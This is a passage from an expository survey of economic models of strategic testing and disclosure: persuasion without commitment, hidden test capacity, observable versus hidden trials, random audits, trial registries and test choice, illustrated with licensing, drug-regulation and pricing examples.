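The lower limit in the first part holds because the agent can always choose a public test that reveals the truth, after which hidden tests no longer matter. The upper limit follows from Kamenica and Gentzkow's result that no form of communication gives the agent more than its commitment payoff. For the second part, the agent makes its public test slightly stricter than the optimal one, so that after a pass the principal prefers granting the licence to refusing it. The agent then uses its remaining capacity on blank tests. It can bring its payoff as close to 1.2 as it likes this way, so no equilibrium can give it less.

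The proof works only if every test uses up one unit of capacity, however little it reveals, and the principal can tell that it has. The first condition fails for a drug company, which cannot use up its research budget on uninformative tests such as coin tosses. The company could still leave itself no capacity for other tests by committing the whole budget to one public trial, but the regulator would have to know the budget.

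### Non-credible beliefs

When the principal does not know the capacity, the agent may be unable to reach its commitment payoff. Dai and colleagues attribute this to beliefs at which the agent would like to reveal more. They call a belief *credible* if, in every state the belief leaves possible, the agent does at least as well at that belief as it would by proving the state. In the three-action example, no belief strictly between 0 and 2/3 is credible, because the agent gets at most a restricted licence there and could get a full one by proving that the system is safe.

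Suppose half the agents can run one further test and half can run none. Each agent starts with its optimal public test, which 200 safe and 400 unsafe systems out of 1,000 pass. The principal would grant all 600 restricted licences if she took the result at face value. But an agent with a further test can find out whether its system is safe and show the result only if it is. The agent gains a full licence if the system is safe and risks nothing otherwise. Agents show this second result for 100 of the safe systems, which leaves 100 safe and 400 unsafe systems with only the public result. Each of these is safe with probability 0.2, so the principal rejects them all, including those whose agents had no further test to run.

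In the equilibrium that is best for the agent, the agent makes the public test stricter, so that only 250 unsafe systems pass along with the 200 safe ones. The probability of safety after a pass is now 4/9. An agent with a further test chooses one passed by all safe systems and 40% of the remaining unsafe ones, and discloses the result only if its system passes. The systems that pass this test are 100 safe and 50 unsafe, which is enough for a full licence. Agents that disclose no further result have 100 safe systems and 200 unsafe ones, so the probability of safety is exactly 1/3 and the principal grants them restricted licences. The agent's average payoff is (150 × 3 + 300 × 2)/1,000 = 1.05. The principal gains 0.15, all of it from the full licences.

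Dai and colleagues derive a formula for the agent's highest equilibrium payoff when it can run at most one further test. In this example it gives

0.4 × max{3 − 1.5q, 2.25 + 0.75q},

where q is the probability that the agent has no further test. The payoff is 1.2 if q is 0 or 1, and it reaches its lowest point, 1.0, at q = 1/3. With other thresholds and payoffs, the shortfall can be almost the whole gap between the commitment payoff and the full-disclosure payoff.

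| Further tests the agent can run | Agent's best equilibrium payoff | Principal's gain in that equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A number the principal knows | 1.20 | 0 |
| None or one, equally likely | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| One with probability 0.8, otherwise none | 1.08 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent loses and the principal gains nothing. Most agents can run a further test, and they run a blank one to prove that they are hiding nothing. Agents without a further test cannot do this, and the principal grants them a restricted licence only half the time. That is just low enough to stop other agents from running an informative test and, if it goes badly, pretending they had no further test. Agents with no further test bear the loss, much as one-test agents did in the running example.

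### How much uncertainty it takes

The first theorem of Dai and colleagues covers *monotone* problems, in which the agent always prefers higher actions and better states make higher actions more attractive to the principal. If the agent's optimal public test leads only to credible beliefs, every distribution of capacities has an equilibrium in which the agent gets its commitment payoff. If the test leads to at least one non-credible belief, then for a range of capacity distributions, every equilibrium gives the agent less than its commitment payoff by at least a fixed amount.

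The proof of the second half compares agents whose capacities differ by one test. The agent with the extra test can copy the other's strategy and keep its last test in reserve. If the copied strategy would leave the principal at a non-credible belief, the agent runs a conclusive test and shows the result only if that helps. Each extra test must therefore raise the agent's payoff. In the three-action example at a prior of 0.2, suppose every agent left the principal's belief at 1/3 whenever the system was safe. Each extra test would then add 0.2, because 20% of systems are safe and a full licence is worth 1 more than a restricted one. The agent's payoff can never exceed 3, so it cannot keep rising this way. With enough equally likely capacities (two in this example), the assumption that the agent gets its commitment payoff leads to a contradiction.

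When the principal can only approve or reject, the agent's optimum always has credible beliefs. A pass already gives the agent its best possible outcome, and a failure proves that the system is unsafe. Uncertainty about capacity therefore never rules out the commitment payoff in the running example or in the prosecutor and judge example.

The second theorem drops monotonicity but needs a stronger condition. In at least one state, the agent must strictly prefer proving the state to leaving the principal with any of the beliefs that the optimal test can produce in that state. If this condition holds and the principal thinks enough different capacities are reasonably likely, the agent gets less than its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The three-action example meets the condition if the prior is below 1/3.

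Some uncertainty can be harmless even when the optimal test leads to a non-credible belief. In an example from Dai and colleagues, four actions pay the agent 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, with belief thresholds at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The prior is 3/8, and one agent in three has no further test. The agent's optimal test would put the belief at 1/4 or 1/2 with equal probability, for an average payoff of 2.5.

Here the agent can get the same result with a blank public test. Agents with a further test then run one that all safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones pass, and they show the result only if it is a pass. A pass puts the principal's belief that the system is safe at 1/2. Agents that show nothing either have no further test or are hiding a failure, and the principal's belief about them as a group is 1/4. An agent with a further test could prove that a safe system is safe, but this would add only 0.5 to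 its payoff, and it prefers a more lenient test.

Dai and colleagues' third theorem states that if one capacity is likely enough, there is an equilibrium in which the agent gets a payoff arbitrarily close to its commitment payoff. The shortfall is at most proportional to the combined probability of the other capacities. In an earlier version of the paper, they show that their results also hold for the agent's average payoff if the agent knows its capacity before it chooses the public test.

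### Reaching the commitment payoff with private tests

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) reach a conclusion more favourable to the agent, although their agent has no public test. The agent learns how many tests it can run, always at least one, and designs and runs them all in private. The principal sees only what the agent shows her. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, there is still an equilibrium in which the agent gets its full commitment payoff.

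Their method works in the running example if the agent can design its own test and has a capacity of one or five, with equal probability. The agent's optimal public test would pass every safe system and two-thirds of unsafe ones. An agent that can repeat a test needs a stricter one. Let z be the probability that an unsafe system fails a single test. The agent runs the test as often as it can and shows one pass if it has one, so the principal rejects an unsafe system only if it fails every time. On average, this must happen for one unsafe system in three:

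(z + z⁵)/2 = 1/3, which gives z ≈ 0.59.

An unsafe system therefore gets a pass with probability 0.41 from a one-test agent and at least one pass with probability 0.93 from a five-test agent. The principal accounts for this, correctly puts the probability of safety after a pass at 0.6 rather than the face-value 0.71, and approves. She approves 83% of systems, the same share as under the agent's optimal public test, and gains nothing because the strictness of the design exactly offsets the selection.

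Arieli and Stewart show that the agent can find such a test for any distribution of capacities, as long as its preferences do not depend on the state. In their example, buyers adopt a product only if the probability of high quality is at least 3/4, and the agent's capacity has no upper limit.

The requirement that every agent has at least one test matters. Arieli and Stewart show that an agent whose preferences do not depend on the state can tolerate a chance of having no test only if that chance does not exceed the probability, in any state, that the optimal test leads to the agent's least preferred outcome. The optimal test in the running example never leads to the rejection of a safe system, so the chance must be zero. If 10% of agents had no test, the principal would reject them all and approve at most 75% of systems. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem because every agent in their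 model has a public test.

Arieli and Stewart also allow the agent's preferences to depend on the state, as long as the principal has a *punishing action*. This is an action she could reasonably take under some belief, and that the agent never prefers, in any state, to what she does under the optimal test. An agent that cares about the state may secretly use one test to learn the truth, and then choose which of its other results to show. In one of their examples, the principal knows that the agent can run three tests, and the agent wants her to lean slightly towards the truth. It learns the truth from one test and runs the other two with a design that gives a "high" result 58% of the time in the low state and 42% of the time in the high state. In the high state, it shows "high" whenever it can. The principal therefore puts the probability of the high state at 2/3 when she sees "high", although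 a "high" result from this design would normally suggest the low state.

### Why the two results differ

The papers seem to contradict each other on the three-action example. Dai and colleagues prove that the agent cannot reach 1.2 in any equilibrium if it is equally likely to have one further test or none. Arieli and Stewart's result implies that it can, if the public test is counted as one of the agent's private tests.

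The difference comes from how the principal may react to unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart use *weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which the principal follows Bayes' rule after seeing anything she expects but may believe anything after a surprise. If she expects results from one particular test and the agent instead shows conclusive proof that the system is safe, she may conclude that it is unsafe and reject it. Because of this threat, an agent with a spare test has no reason to look for such proof.

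Dai and colleagues use a stricter concept, *perfect extended Bayesian equilibrium*, under which the principal can never believe in a state that the evidence rules out. She must therefore grant a full licence when shown proof of safety, so an agent with a spare test will look for that proof and show it.

In a revised version of *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) also require the principal to respect conclusive evidence. The agent can still get its commitment payoff if the principal has a suitable punishment for every set of states that the evidence might leave open. When the agent's preferences do not depend on the state, this condition is the same as the credibility condition of Dai and colleagues.

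The two papers therefore agree about plain approval decisions, and they differ about the three-action example only because Arieli and Stewart let the principal disbelieve proof. A reader who finds that unreasonable has reason to side with Dai and colleagues there. Arieli and Stewart reply that requiring the principal to respect conclusive evidence has no effect if no test can rule out a state completely, and that few real tests can. But under the concept that Dai and colleagues use, the principal must also take results at face value, even inconclusive ones, if the agent shows as many as the largest possible capacity allows. So when the agent can run at most one further test, a strong but inconclusive result is enough to win a full licence.

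The papers also differ in whether a result holds in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium. This difference affects what a principal can expect, but it does not explain the contradiction, because a payoff that the agent gets in no equilibrium cannot be one that it gets in some equilibrium. The table applies to monotone problems in which the agent's preferences do not depend on the state and every agent has at least one test.

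| What the principal knows and may believe | Optimal test leads only to credible beliefs | Optimal test leads to a non-credible belief |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the capacity and must respect evidence | Commitment payoff in every equilibrium | Commitment payoff in every equilibrium |
| She does not know the capacity but must respect evidence | Commitment payoff in some equilibrium | Less in every equilibrium, if enough capacities are likely |
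| She does not know the capacity and may disbelieve surprising evidence | Commitment payoff in some equilibrium | Commitment payoff in some equilibrium |

### What a disclosed capacity is worth to the principal

Both papers analyse the agent's payoff rather than the principal's, so any conclusion about hers is an inference from their results. When the test is fixed, learning the capacity raises her gain in the running example from 0.39 to 0.54. When the agent designs the test and she knows the capacity, the agent gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium and she gains nothing. Knowing the capacity removes her reason to suspect hidden results, so she can no longer discount the result of a lenient test. Only that suspicion could have pushed the agent towards a more informative test.

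In the three-action example, learning which tests were possible can leave the principal worse off. If the agent is equally likely to have one further test or none, disclosing its capacity raises the agent's best payoff from 1.05 to 1.20 and lowers the principal's gain from 0.15 to zero.

In the running example, disclosing capacities may not make the principal worse off, because the equilibrium that Arieli and Stewart construct already leaves her with no gain. Disclosure would then only shift approvals between agents, raising the approval rate of one-test agents from 70% to 83% and lowering that of five-test agents from 96% to 83%.

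But hidden capacities also allow equilibria that are much better for the principal. Dai and colleagues prove that if the principal knows of no upper limit on the agent's capacity, there is an equilibrium in which the agent reveals the truth in its public test. The principal assumes the worst that the evidence allows, and blank tests cannot reassure her, because the agent might always have run one more test and hidden the result. In the running example, the agent would get approval 50% of the time and the principal would gain 1.00, the full value of knowing the truth. Disclosing the exact capacity eliminates this equilibrium.

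She cannot count on that equilibrium either. Dai and colleagues find that the usual criteria for choosing among equilibria in disclosure games have little effect here, and that both the full-disclosure equilibrium and the one with the commitment payoff survive if each further test or disclosure carries a small cost. A principal who could bind herself in advance would not depend on which equilibrium arises. She could announce that she will approve only on conclusive proof of safety, and if a test that provides such proof exists and costs the agent nothing, the agent would run it whatever the agent's capacity.

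The full-disclosure equilibrium also survives if the principal is almost certain of the capacity. Suppose she is 99% sure that the agent can run exactly three further tests, and spreads the remaining 1% over all higher numbers. In the running example, the agent then gets approval 83% of the time in one equilibrium and 50% of the time in another. To be sure of the 83% rate, the agent therefore has to rule out even a remote suspicion that its capacity is higher.

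## How observing all tests changes how much is tested

In the running example, the agent has so far run every test it could. If the principal sees the whole record, an agent that wants approval has no reason to run them all. Suppose it can run up to five tests, one after another, and she sees each result. If the system passes the first test, the probability that it is safe is 0.69 and she would approve it, so the agent stops, because more tests could only change her mind. If the system fails the first test, the agent keeps testing, but she will now approve only after three passes in a row. Overall, she approves 71% of systems and gains 0.32 per system, which is barely more than the 0.30 from one honest test and much less than the 0.79 she would gain if the agent ran all five.

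If the principal has the power, she can order the agent to run all five tests. Otherwise, the amount of testing depends on what the agent expects her to see, and she sometimes makes better decisions when she sees less.

### A company that tolerates more doubt than the regulator

Herresthal works this out for a company with a lower approval threshold than the regulator. A player with approval threshold s gets 1 if the principal approves a safe drug, s/(1 − s) if she rejects an unsafe one, and 0 if she makes a mistake. If the drug is safe with probability q, the player's expected payoff is q from approval and (1 − q)s/(1 − s) from rejection, and the two are equal at q = s. A principal with a threshold of 0.6 therefore gets 1.5 for each unsafe drug she rejects. Differences in her payoff are half as large on this scale as in the running example, which uses +2 and −3.

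The company can test free of charge until a deadline T. It may stop earlier, but it cannot start again. During testing, conclusive proof of safety arrives at rate λ₁ if the drug is safe, and conclusive proof of danger arrives at rate λ₀ if it is unsafe. Herresthal assumes that λ₁ is larger than λ₀. A trial that produces no proof is then mildly bad news, because a safe drug is more likely to produce proof than an unsafe one. Her example is a trial in which more treated than untreated patients drop out for unknown reasons.

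Until a signal arrives, the probability of safety falls according to

dq/dt = −(λ₁ − λ₀) q (1 − q),

which means that the log odds of safety fall at the constant rate λ₁ − λ₀.

Take a prior of 0.7, a principal with a threshold of 0.6, signal rates of 2 for safe drugs and 1 for unsafe ones, and a deadline of 1. If no signal has arrived by the deadline, the probability of safety is

0.7e⁻² / (0.7e⁻² + 0.3e⁻¹) ≈ 0.46,

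and the principal would reject if she knew this.

### When the agent stops testing in public

If the principal sees the test record and initially leans against approval, the agent tests until the deadline. More testing cannot hurt the agent, because she will reject unless she sees proof of safety.

In the example she leans towards approval, and the agent can test safely only until the probability of safety has drifted down to her threshold s. This happens at the time

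t* = [log(q₀/(1 − q₀)) − log(s/(1 − s))] / (λ₁ − λ₀),

where q₀ is the prior. Here t* is 0.847 − 0.405, or 0.44.

In an example with 1,000 drugs, 700 are safe and 300 are unsafe. By time 0.44, signals have revealed whether each drug is safe for all but 289 safe and 193 unsafe drugs. If the agent stops testing then, the principal approves all of these remaining drugs. If the agent continues until the deadline, signals reveal that another 195 drugs are safe and 83 are unsafe, and the principal rejects the 95 safe and 110 unsafe drugs that still have no signal. Continuing therefore means that the principal rejects all 193 unsafe drugs, but also 95 safe ones she would have approved.

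Whether that is a good exchange depends on the agent's own threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent values the rejection of an unsafe drug at 0.25. Continuing to test would gain it 48 and lose it 95, so it stops. With a threshold of 0.4, it values a rejection at 0.67. Continuing would then gain it 129 and lose it 95, so it continues. The agent never stops between 0.44 and the deadline, because once the principal would reject without a signal, more testing can only help the agent.

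The critical threshold, at which the agent is indifferent, satisfies

s_A/(1 − s_A) = [s/(1 − s)] × exp(−λ₁(T − t*)).

In the example the right-hand side is 1.5 × exp(−1.116), or 0.49, so the critical threshold is 0.33.

### What silence means when testing is hidden

Under hidden testing, the agent either shows the principal the whole record at the deadline or says nothing.

An agent with a threshold below 0.46 wants approval unless it has proof of danger, and Herresthal shows that it can get this outcome. The agent tests until the deadline, shows the record if the drug has proved unsafe, and otherwise stays silent, even if it has proof of safety. Testing proves 190 of the 300 unsafe drugs to be unsafe. The principal hears nothing about the other 110 or the 700 safe ones, so the probability of safety given silence is 700/810, or 0.86. She approves all 810, although she would reject the 205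 that produced no signal if she could see the records.

The agent now has no reason to stop early. Further testing leads to rejection only if it proves the drug unsafe, and in that case the agent wants rejection too.

| Regime and agent's threshold | Safe drugs approved | Unsafe drugs approved | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable, 0.2 | 700 | 193 | 0.861 | 0.727 |
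| Hidden, 0.2 | 700 | 110 | 0.984 | 0.747 |
| Observable, 0.4 | 605 | 0 | 1.055 | 0.805 |
| Hidden, 0.4 | 700 | 110 | 0.984 | 0.826 |

If the agent has a threshold of 0.2, hiding the record raises the principal's payoff by 0.12, because she rejects 83 more unsafe drugs without rejecting any more safe ones. If the agent has a threshold of 0.4, hiding the record lowers her payoff by 0.07. That agent would have tested until the deadline anyway, so secrecy only lets it conceal the absence of a signal.

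### Who gains from hiding the record

Herresthal's Proposition 4 compares the two regimes for all combinations of thresholds, assuming that the agent favours approval at the start and that the principal would reject if a full period of testing produced no signal. The table applies the proposition to a prior of 0.7, with the same signal rates and deadline.

| Principal's threshold | Agent's threshold | Effect of hiding the record |
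|---|---|---|
| 0.46 to 0.70 | Up to the critical level (0.33 if hers is 0.6) | Both gain |
| 0.46 to 0.70 | From the critical level to 0.46 | The agent gains and the principal loses |
| 0.70 to 0.86 | Below 0.46 | The agent gains and the principal loses |
| Above 0.86 | Any | No difference |
| Any | 0.46 or more | No difference |

A principal with a threshold between 0.70 and 0.86 leans against approval, so the agent tests until the deadline in either regime, and not seeing what it found can only hurt her. With a threshold above 0.86, she would reject a drug if she heard nothing about it, so the agent has to prove the drug is safe. An agent with a threshold of at least 0.46 agrees with her about every result that could be on record at the deadline, so it has no reason to hide any of them.

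The principal benefits from hidden testing only when her conflict with the agent is large. Her payoff under hidden testing is the same for every agent threshold below 0.46, but under observable testing it drops from 1.055 to 0.861 when the threshold falls below 0.33, because the agent then stops testing at 0.44. Herresthal points out that hidden testing has the same outcome as letting the agent make the decision. So when the agent's threshold is 0.2, the principal does better letting the agent decide after a full set of tests than deciding herself after the few it would run in public.

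### Looking at the record some of the time

The principal can do better still with a random audit. In Herresthal's Proposition 5, the principal sees the whole record with probability p, whatever it contains, and otherwise sees only what the agent chooses to show. The agent tolerates some risk of exposure and goes back to stopping early only when p is too high.

Per 1,000 drugs, an agent with a threshold of 0.2 gains 20.6 by testing from 0.44 to the deadline if she does not see the record, since it values each of the 83 extra rejections at 0.25. If she does see it, the agent loses 46.5, the difference between the 95 and the 48 above. It continues as long as

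(1 − p) × 20.6 ≥ p × 46.5,

so the best audit probability for her is 0.31. Her payoff is then 1.006, compared with 0.984 if she never looks. The agent's payoff falls back to 0.727, the same as under observable testing.

The principal has to know the agent's threshold to choose the best audit probability, which is 0.11 if the threshold is 0.1 and 0.75 if it is 0.3. If the threshold is 0.2, never auditing leaves her 0.022 worse off than the best audit would, but auditing slightly too often makes the agent stop at 0.44 and leaves her 0.145 worse off. A principal who is unsure of the threshold should therefore audit less often than her best guess suggests.

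An order to test until the deadline and publish everything would give the principal 1.055 whatever the agent's threshold, which is more than any audit would give her. An agent with a threshold of 0.2 would get 0.68, less than the 0.70 it gets with no tests, so it would comply only if the principal could enforce the order. Herresthal cites evidence that drug companies often fail to carry out the post-approval studies that regulators request. She also quotes Peter Lurie of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who complained that the regulator's only sanction was to take the drug off the market, which would often harm public health. Herresthal's case for secrecy is strongest where a regulator has trouble enforcing its requests for tests.

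### How fragile the gain is

These results describe the agent's preferred equilibrium. Hidden testing has another equilibrium, in which the principal rejects any drug if the agent tells her nothing about it. The agent then tests as it would if observed and shows its record, so both players get the same payoffs as under observable testing. Depending on the equilibrium, a principal who chooses not to observe the tests may therefore gain 0.12 or nothing when the agent's threshold is 0.2, and lose 0.07 or nothing when it is 0.4.

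The agent-preferred equilibrium also needs agents with proof of safety to withhold it. If they showed it, only agents whose drugs had no signal would stay silent, and the principal would reject those drugs. Herresthal mentions two reasons why an agent might show its proof. It may fear that the principal has a threshold above 0.86 and will reject a silent agent. Or delay may hurt the agent, so that once it has proof it wants a decision at once. In both cases the agent faces the same choice as when its tests are public. The principal can remove the fear of rejection by announcing that she will approve without proof.

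The principal's gain also depends on testing being free. Under hidden testing, the tests between 0.44 and the deadline are worth 0.021 per drug to an agent with a threshold of 0.2, but only 0.004 to an agent with a threshold of 0.05. The principal gains 0.12 in both cases, but even a small cost of testing would make the second agent stop. She most needs to leave records hidden when agents care least about safety, but those agents also have the least reason to use the privacy to run more tests.

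A bigger limitation is that the principal in Herresthal's model never gains from hidden testing if trials reveal unsafe drugs faster than safe ones. A trial without a signal is then good news, so the agent always keeps testing. Many safety tests work this way, since each month without a serious adverse event is reassuring.

The gain returns when evidence accumulates gradually and can point either way. Herresthal models this with a running total of results that drifts up for a safe drug and down for an unsafe one. An agent testing in public still stops early, but only near the deadline. Before then, enough time remains for the evidence to show whether the drug is safe, so the players are less likely to end up disagreeing. Suppose a full period of testing produces a score that separates safe from unsafe drugs by two standard deviations. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.2, the agent keeps testing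 regardless of the results during the first half of the period, and in the second half it stops whenever the probability of safety is at 0.6. If the agent's threshold is low enough, both players can gain from hidden testing even when the principal leans slightly against approval. Gradual evidence also removes the problem with delay, because an agent that waits may learn more.

### An agent that only wants approval

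The gain disappears if the agent does not mind unsafe drugs being approved. Herresthal shows that both players then get the same payoffs whether testing is hidden or observable. If the principal leans towards approval, the agent runs no tests in either case. If she leans against it, she cannot approve a drug when the agent discloses nothing, because an agent that expected this would run no tests. The agent therefore has to show her evidence, and it faces the same choices as when testing is observable.

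Brocas and Carrillo had reached the same conclusion for an agent of this kind in *A Theory of Influence* (2005), later published as *Influence through ignorance* (2007). Their agent has an endless supply of free tests, each only slightly informative, and decides after each one whether to continue. Both players see every result.

In the running example, with a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, such an agent tests until the probability of safety reaches 0.6 and then stops. If the results go against it, it keeps testing until the system is almost certainly unsafe. Beliefs are right on average, so the probability of safety reaches 0.6 before it reaches zero in 0.5/0.6 of cases, or 83%. This is the agent's commitment payoff, which leaves the principal with no gain. The agent gets it just by choosing when to stop, without designing a test or hiding a result. The accuracy of each test makes no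 difference as long as the belief moves in small steps.

A university press release about the article, *Too much information?* (2008), illustrates this with a drug company that has to publish all its studies. If early trials show no short-term side effects, the company may choose not to run follow-up trials.

The principal is much better off if she can also investigate. Suppose she can learn the truth about the system in the running example at a cost of 0.3. She will approve without investigating only if the probability of safety is at least 0.9. Below that, investigating is worth the cost, unless the system is so likely to be unsafe that she rejects it anyway. In the equilibrium that Brocas and Carrillo describe, the agent keeps testing until the probability of safety reaches 0.9 or falls to zero. The principal therefore never investigates, but she approves 56% of systems and her gain rises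 from zero to 0.83.

Brocas and Carrillo find that an agent who tests in private and then chooses what to reveal stops at the same points as one who tests in public, and that both players get the same payoffs because of unravelling. But they assume that the agent can prove exactly what it believes, which requires proof that it has no other results. Herresthal similarly assumes that the agent can show its complete record. Under such assumptions, an agent can always do at least as well in private as in public. The results differ if the agent cannot prove that its record is complete.

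### Testing to avoid suspicion

Older work explains why an agent might run more tests in private even if it would prefer not to. Suppose buyers pay a price equal to the probability that a product is safe, which is initially 0.5, and a test that costs the seller 0.1 reveals whether it is safe.

If the law requires the seller to disclose any test result, buyers can trust that a seller without a result has not tested, so an untested product sells for 0.5. A tested product sells for 1 or 0 with equal probability, also averaging 0.5, so the seller does not test and saves the 0.1 that testing costs.

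If disclosure is voluntary, buyers will not keep paying 0.5 for a product without a result. If they did, the seller could test in secret, sell for 1 after a good result, and hide a bad result and sell for 0.5. That would earn 0.75 on average, or 0.65 after the cost of the test. Buyers therefore expect the seller to have tested and pay nothing if it shows no result. The seller has to test and ends up with 0.4, less than under mandatory disclosure. With these numbers, the argument applies to any test that costs less than 0.25.

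Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) called this relation paradoxical because, in its model, a seller fails to test and disclose only when disclosure is mandatory. Herresthal notes that Joseph Farrell reached a similar conclusion the same year. In Herresthal's model, the agent tests more when testing is private because it then controls the decision, and suspicion is not a factor.

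More testing is not always good for society. In the example, the test moves money between seller and buyer but doesn't change who gets the product or how they use it, so the 0.1 is wasted. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes this kind of information from information that can raise the value of the item sold. In his model, voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information, and mandatory disclosure is better when sellers acquire it. Buyers, however, may look for socially useful information only if they are allowed to keep it to themselves.

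Later papers found exceptions. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, mandatory disclosure does not give the best possible outcome if sellers already know more than buyers before investigating. *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* considers a party that cannot prove it found nothing. Under voluntary disclosure, that party has too much incentive to investigate if it has all the bargaining power, but may have too little if it has less bargaining power.

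Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, accept that mandatory disclosure is better for any given stock of information, because buyers who know the risks can avoid a dangerous product or use it more carefully. But they find that firms learn more about risks when they can keep quiet about bad news, and that this can make voluntary disclosure better for society overall. Their 2006 working paper reports the same result when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless, so it does not mind revealing the risks, and the two disclosure rules are equivalent. A principal who can make the agent pay for bad outcomes therefore has less need to choose between more testing and more disclosure.

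The principal's suspicion that the agent is hiding failures can also help her in the running example, where the agent wants only approval. If she does not see the record, she cannot tell an agent that stopped after one pass from one that ran five tests and hid four failures. She can insist on four passes, and the agent then runs all the tests it needs to find them. Her gain is 0.79, compared with 0.32 when she sees the record. The agent's chance of approval is 50% instead of 71%, so it would let her see the record if it could.

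But the principal has to refuse reports of only two passes. If she is known to accept them, every agent with at least two passes will show just two, and the probability of safety given such a report is 0.601. Approving is then reasonable, so this is also an equilibrium, but her gain is only 0.005.

Emeric Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009) finds a more favourable outcome for the principal. As Herresthal describes it, an agent decides in advance how much costly research to do, and does more if the principal cannot see the amount, because it wants a larger pool of results to select from. The principal still infers all of the results through unravelling, so she gains from the extra research, which the agent pays for. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) find a similar benefit when the agent can choose how informative each test is. Their agent runs a single test whether or not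 the principal can observe testing, but it picks a more informative one in private, because this convinces the principal that it would not have run another after a bad result.

Secrecy hurts the agent in Henry's model, which would like to commit to full disclosure but cannot, while Herresthal's agent can show everything but does better by not doing so. Predicting who gains from a disclosure rule therefore requires knowing whether the agent can prove that it has stopped testing and how much it dislikes a bad approval.

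### Trial registries and results databases

A clinical trial registry lets a company prove how many trials it has run, if registration is compulsory and complete. The registry lists trials when they start, and a separate database holds their results. Dahm, González and Porteiro compared combinations of the two in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (2009). According to Herresthal, they found that a compulsory registry with a voluntary database is enough for full transparency. Unravelling works here because everyone knows which trials took place. But the combination discourages investment in research, compared with a voluntary database alone.

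Their later paper, *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (2018), considers how strictly a regulator should monitor reporting. At an intermediate level of monitoring, companies may run trials but only some disclose negative findings. Stricter monitoring may lead some of the companies hiding findings to stop running trials, so imperfect enforcement can be the best policy. Herresthal reaches a similar conclusion with her random audits, though her reasoning applies even to a single company whose threshold the regulator knows.

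Her own prediction about registries concerns trials run after a drug reaches the market. Without a registry, a company can test in private and withdraw the drug if it falls short of the company's own standard. With a registry, a company that tolerates a lot of doubt avoids tests that might produce weak evidence of danger, because the regulator could withdraw the drug on evidence too weak to make the company want to withdraw it. The company then also misses any strong evidence those tests would have produced. If the company's standard is close to the regulator's, a registry improves the regulator's decisions.

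Herresthal applies the same argument to academic journals that accept only registered experiments. A researcher who has one supportive result and strongly wants to publish may avoid a second experiment, because a mildly unfavourable result would put off the editor without changing the researcher's mind. The same researcher might run the experiment in private and drop the paper if the hypothesis failed badly. However, Herresthal also cites a model of competing researchers by Gall and Maniadis (2019), in which preventing selective reporting also discourages worse practices such as fabrication.

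These predictions are theoretical and depend on quantities that regulators would find hard to measure, especially the company's own threshold. They also assume that companies follow the rules, but most of the US trials in the count that Dai and colleagues cite missed their reporting deadline. Late reporting differs from the partial transparency that some of the models recommend because sponsors can choose which results to delay, while a random audit would expose good and bad records equally often.

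Late reporting on this scale also weakens unravelling, much as in Dye's model. Take the running example with a prior of 0.8, and suppose that 59% of results are missing when the principal decides, the same share as in that count. The missing results include every failure and a random selection of the passes. Failures make up 20% of all results, so most of the missing ones are passes, and a system with a missing result is safe with probability 0.73. She therefore approves these systems, including every one whose agent hid a failure. She would start to reject systems with missing results only if at least two-thirds of all results arrived on time.

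## Which test the agent picks when part of its choice is hidden

A principal who cannot see how many tests the agent ran may also not know which kind it ran. An agent that shows no result seldom says what it was testing. Even when it shows a result, some features of the test may stay hidden. Both kinds of missing information affect which test the agent picks.

### The test that makes silence look worst

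*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies an agent that privately picks one test from a set and then sells an asset. As in Dye's model, the agent may end up without a result and can hide a bad one by claiming to have none. Buyers learn which test the agent picked only if it shows them a result, and they pay the asset's expected value given what they see.

Suppose a system is safe with probability 0.5 and buyers pay a price equal to the probability that it is safe. The agent can pick the strict test from earlier, which passes half of safe systems and no unsafe ones, or the lenient test, which passes all safe systems and half of unsafe ones. Each test produces a result 80% of the time.

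| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent has a pass to show | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Price after a pass | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Price after silence, if buyers know the test | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Average price | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If buyers could see which test the agent picked, it would not care which one it ran, because both bring 0.50 on average. If the tests cost anything, the agent would run neither.

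If buyers cannot see the choice and expect the strict test, they pay 0.375 after silence. An agent that secretly switches to the lenient test then sells at 0.67 in 60% of cases and at 0.375 in the rest, for an average of 0.55, so buyers cannot keep expecting the strict test. If they expect the lenient test, they pay only 0.25 after silence. A system that fails the strict test is still safe with probability 1/3, so an agent that switched to the strict test would show failures too, but it would still average only 0.45. The agent therefore picks the lenient test.

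DeMarzo and colleagues call the general rule the *minimum principle*. In equilibrium, the agent picks the test and the disclosure policy that together minimise the value buyers infer from silence. For any one test, this value N solves

N = E[value | no result, or a result worth at most N].

The proof follows the same steps as the example. If buyers know which test the agent ran, they pay the right price on average, so the agent earns the asset's expected value whichever test it picks. Suppose instead that buyers expect test A, but the agent secretly runs test B, under which silence would be worth less. The agent gets the correct price for every result it shows, but when it stays silent, it gets the higher price that goes with A, so on average it earns more than the asset is worth. The agent can gain from such a switch unless buyers expect the test with the lowest N. DeMarzo and colleagues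 see this as a generalisation of unravelling, because buyers interpret silence in the worst way the available tests allow.

Hiding the choice has some good effects. The agent will pay for a test, up to 0.25 in this example, to avoid the low price it gets for disclosing nothing, just as the seller tested to avoid suspicion. DeMarzo and colleagues also prove that the agent prefers one test to another if the first is more informative and produces a result whenever the second does.

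But many pairs of tests have no such ranking, and the agent may then pick the one that is worse for the principal. In the running example, the lenient test is worth 0.20 to the principal and the strict test is worth 0.40.

### Why the tests are pass/fail, and easy

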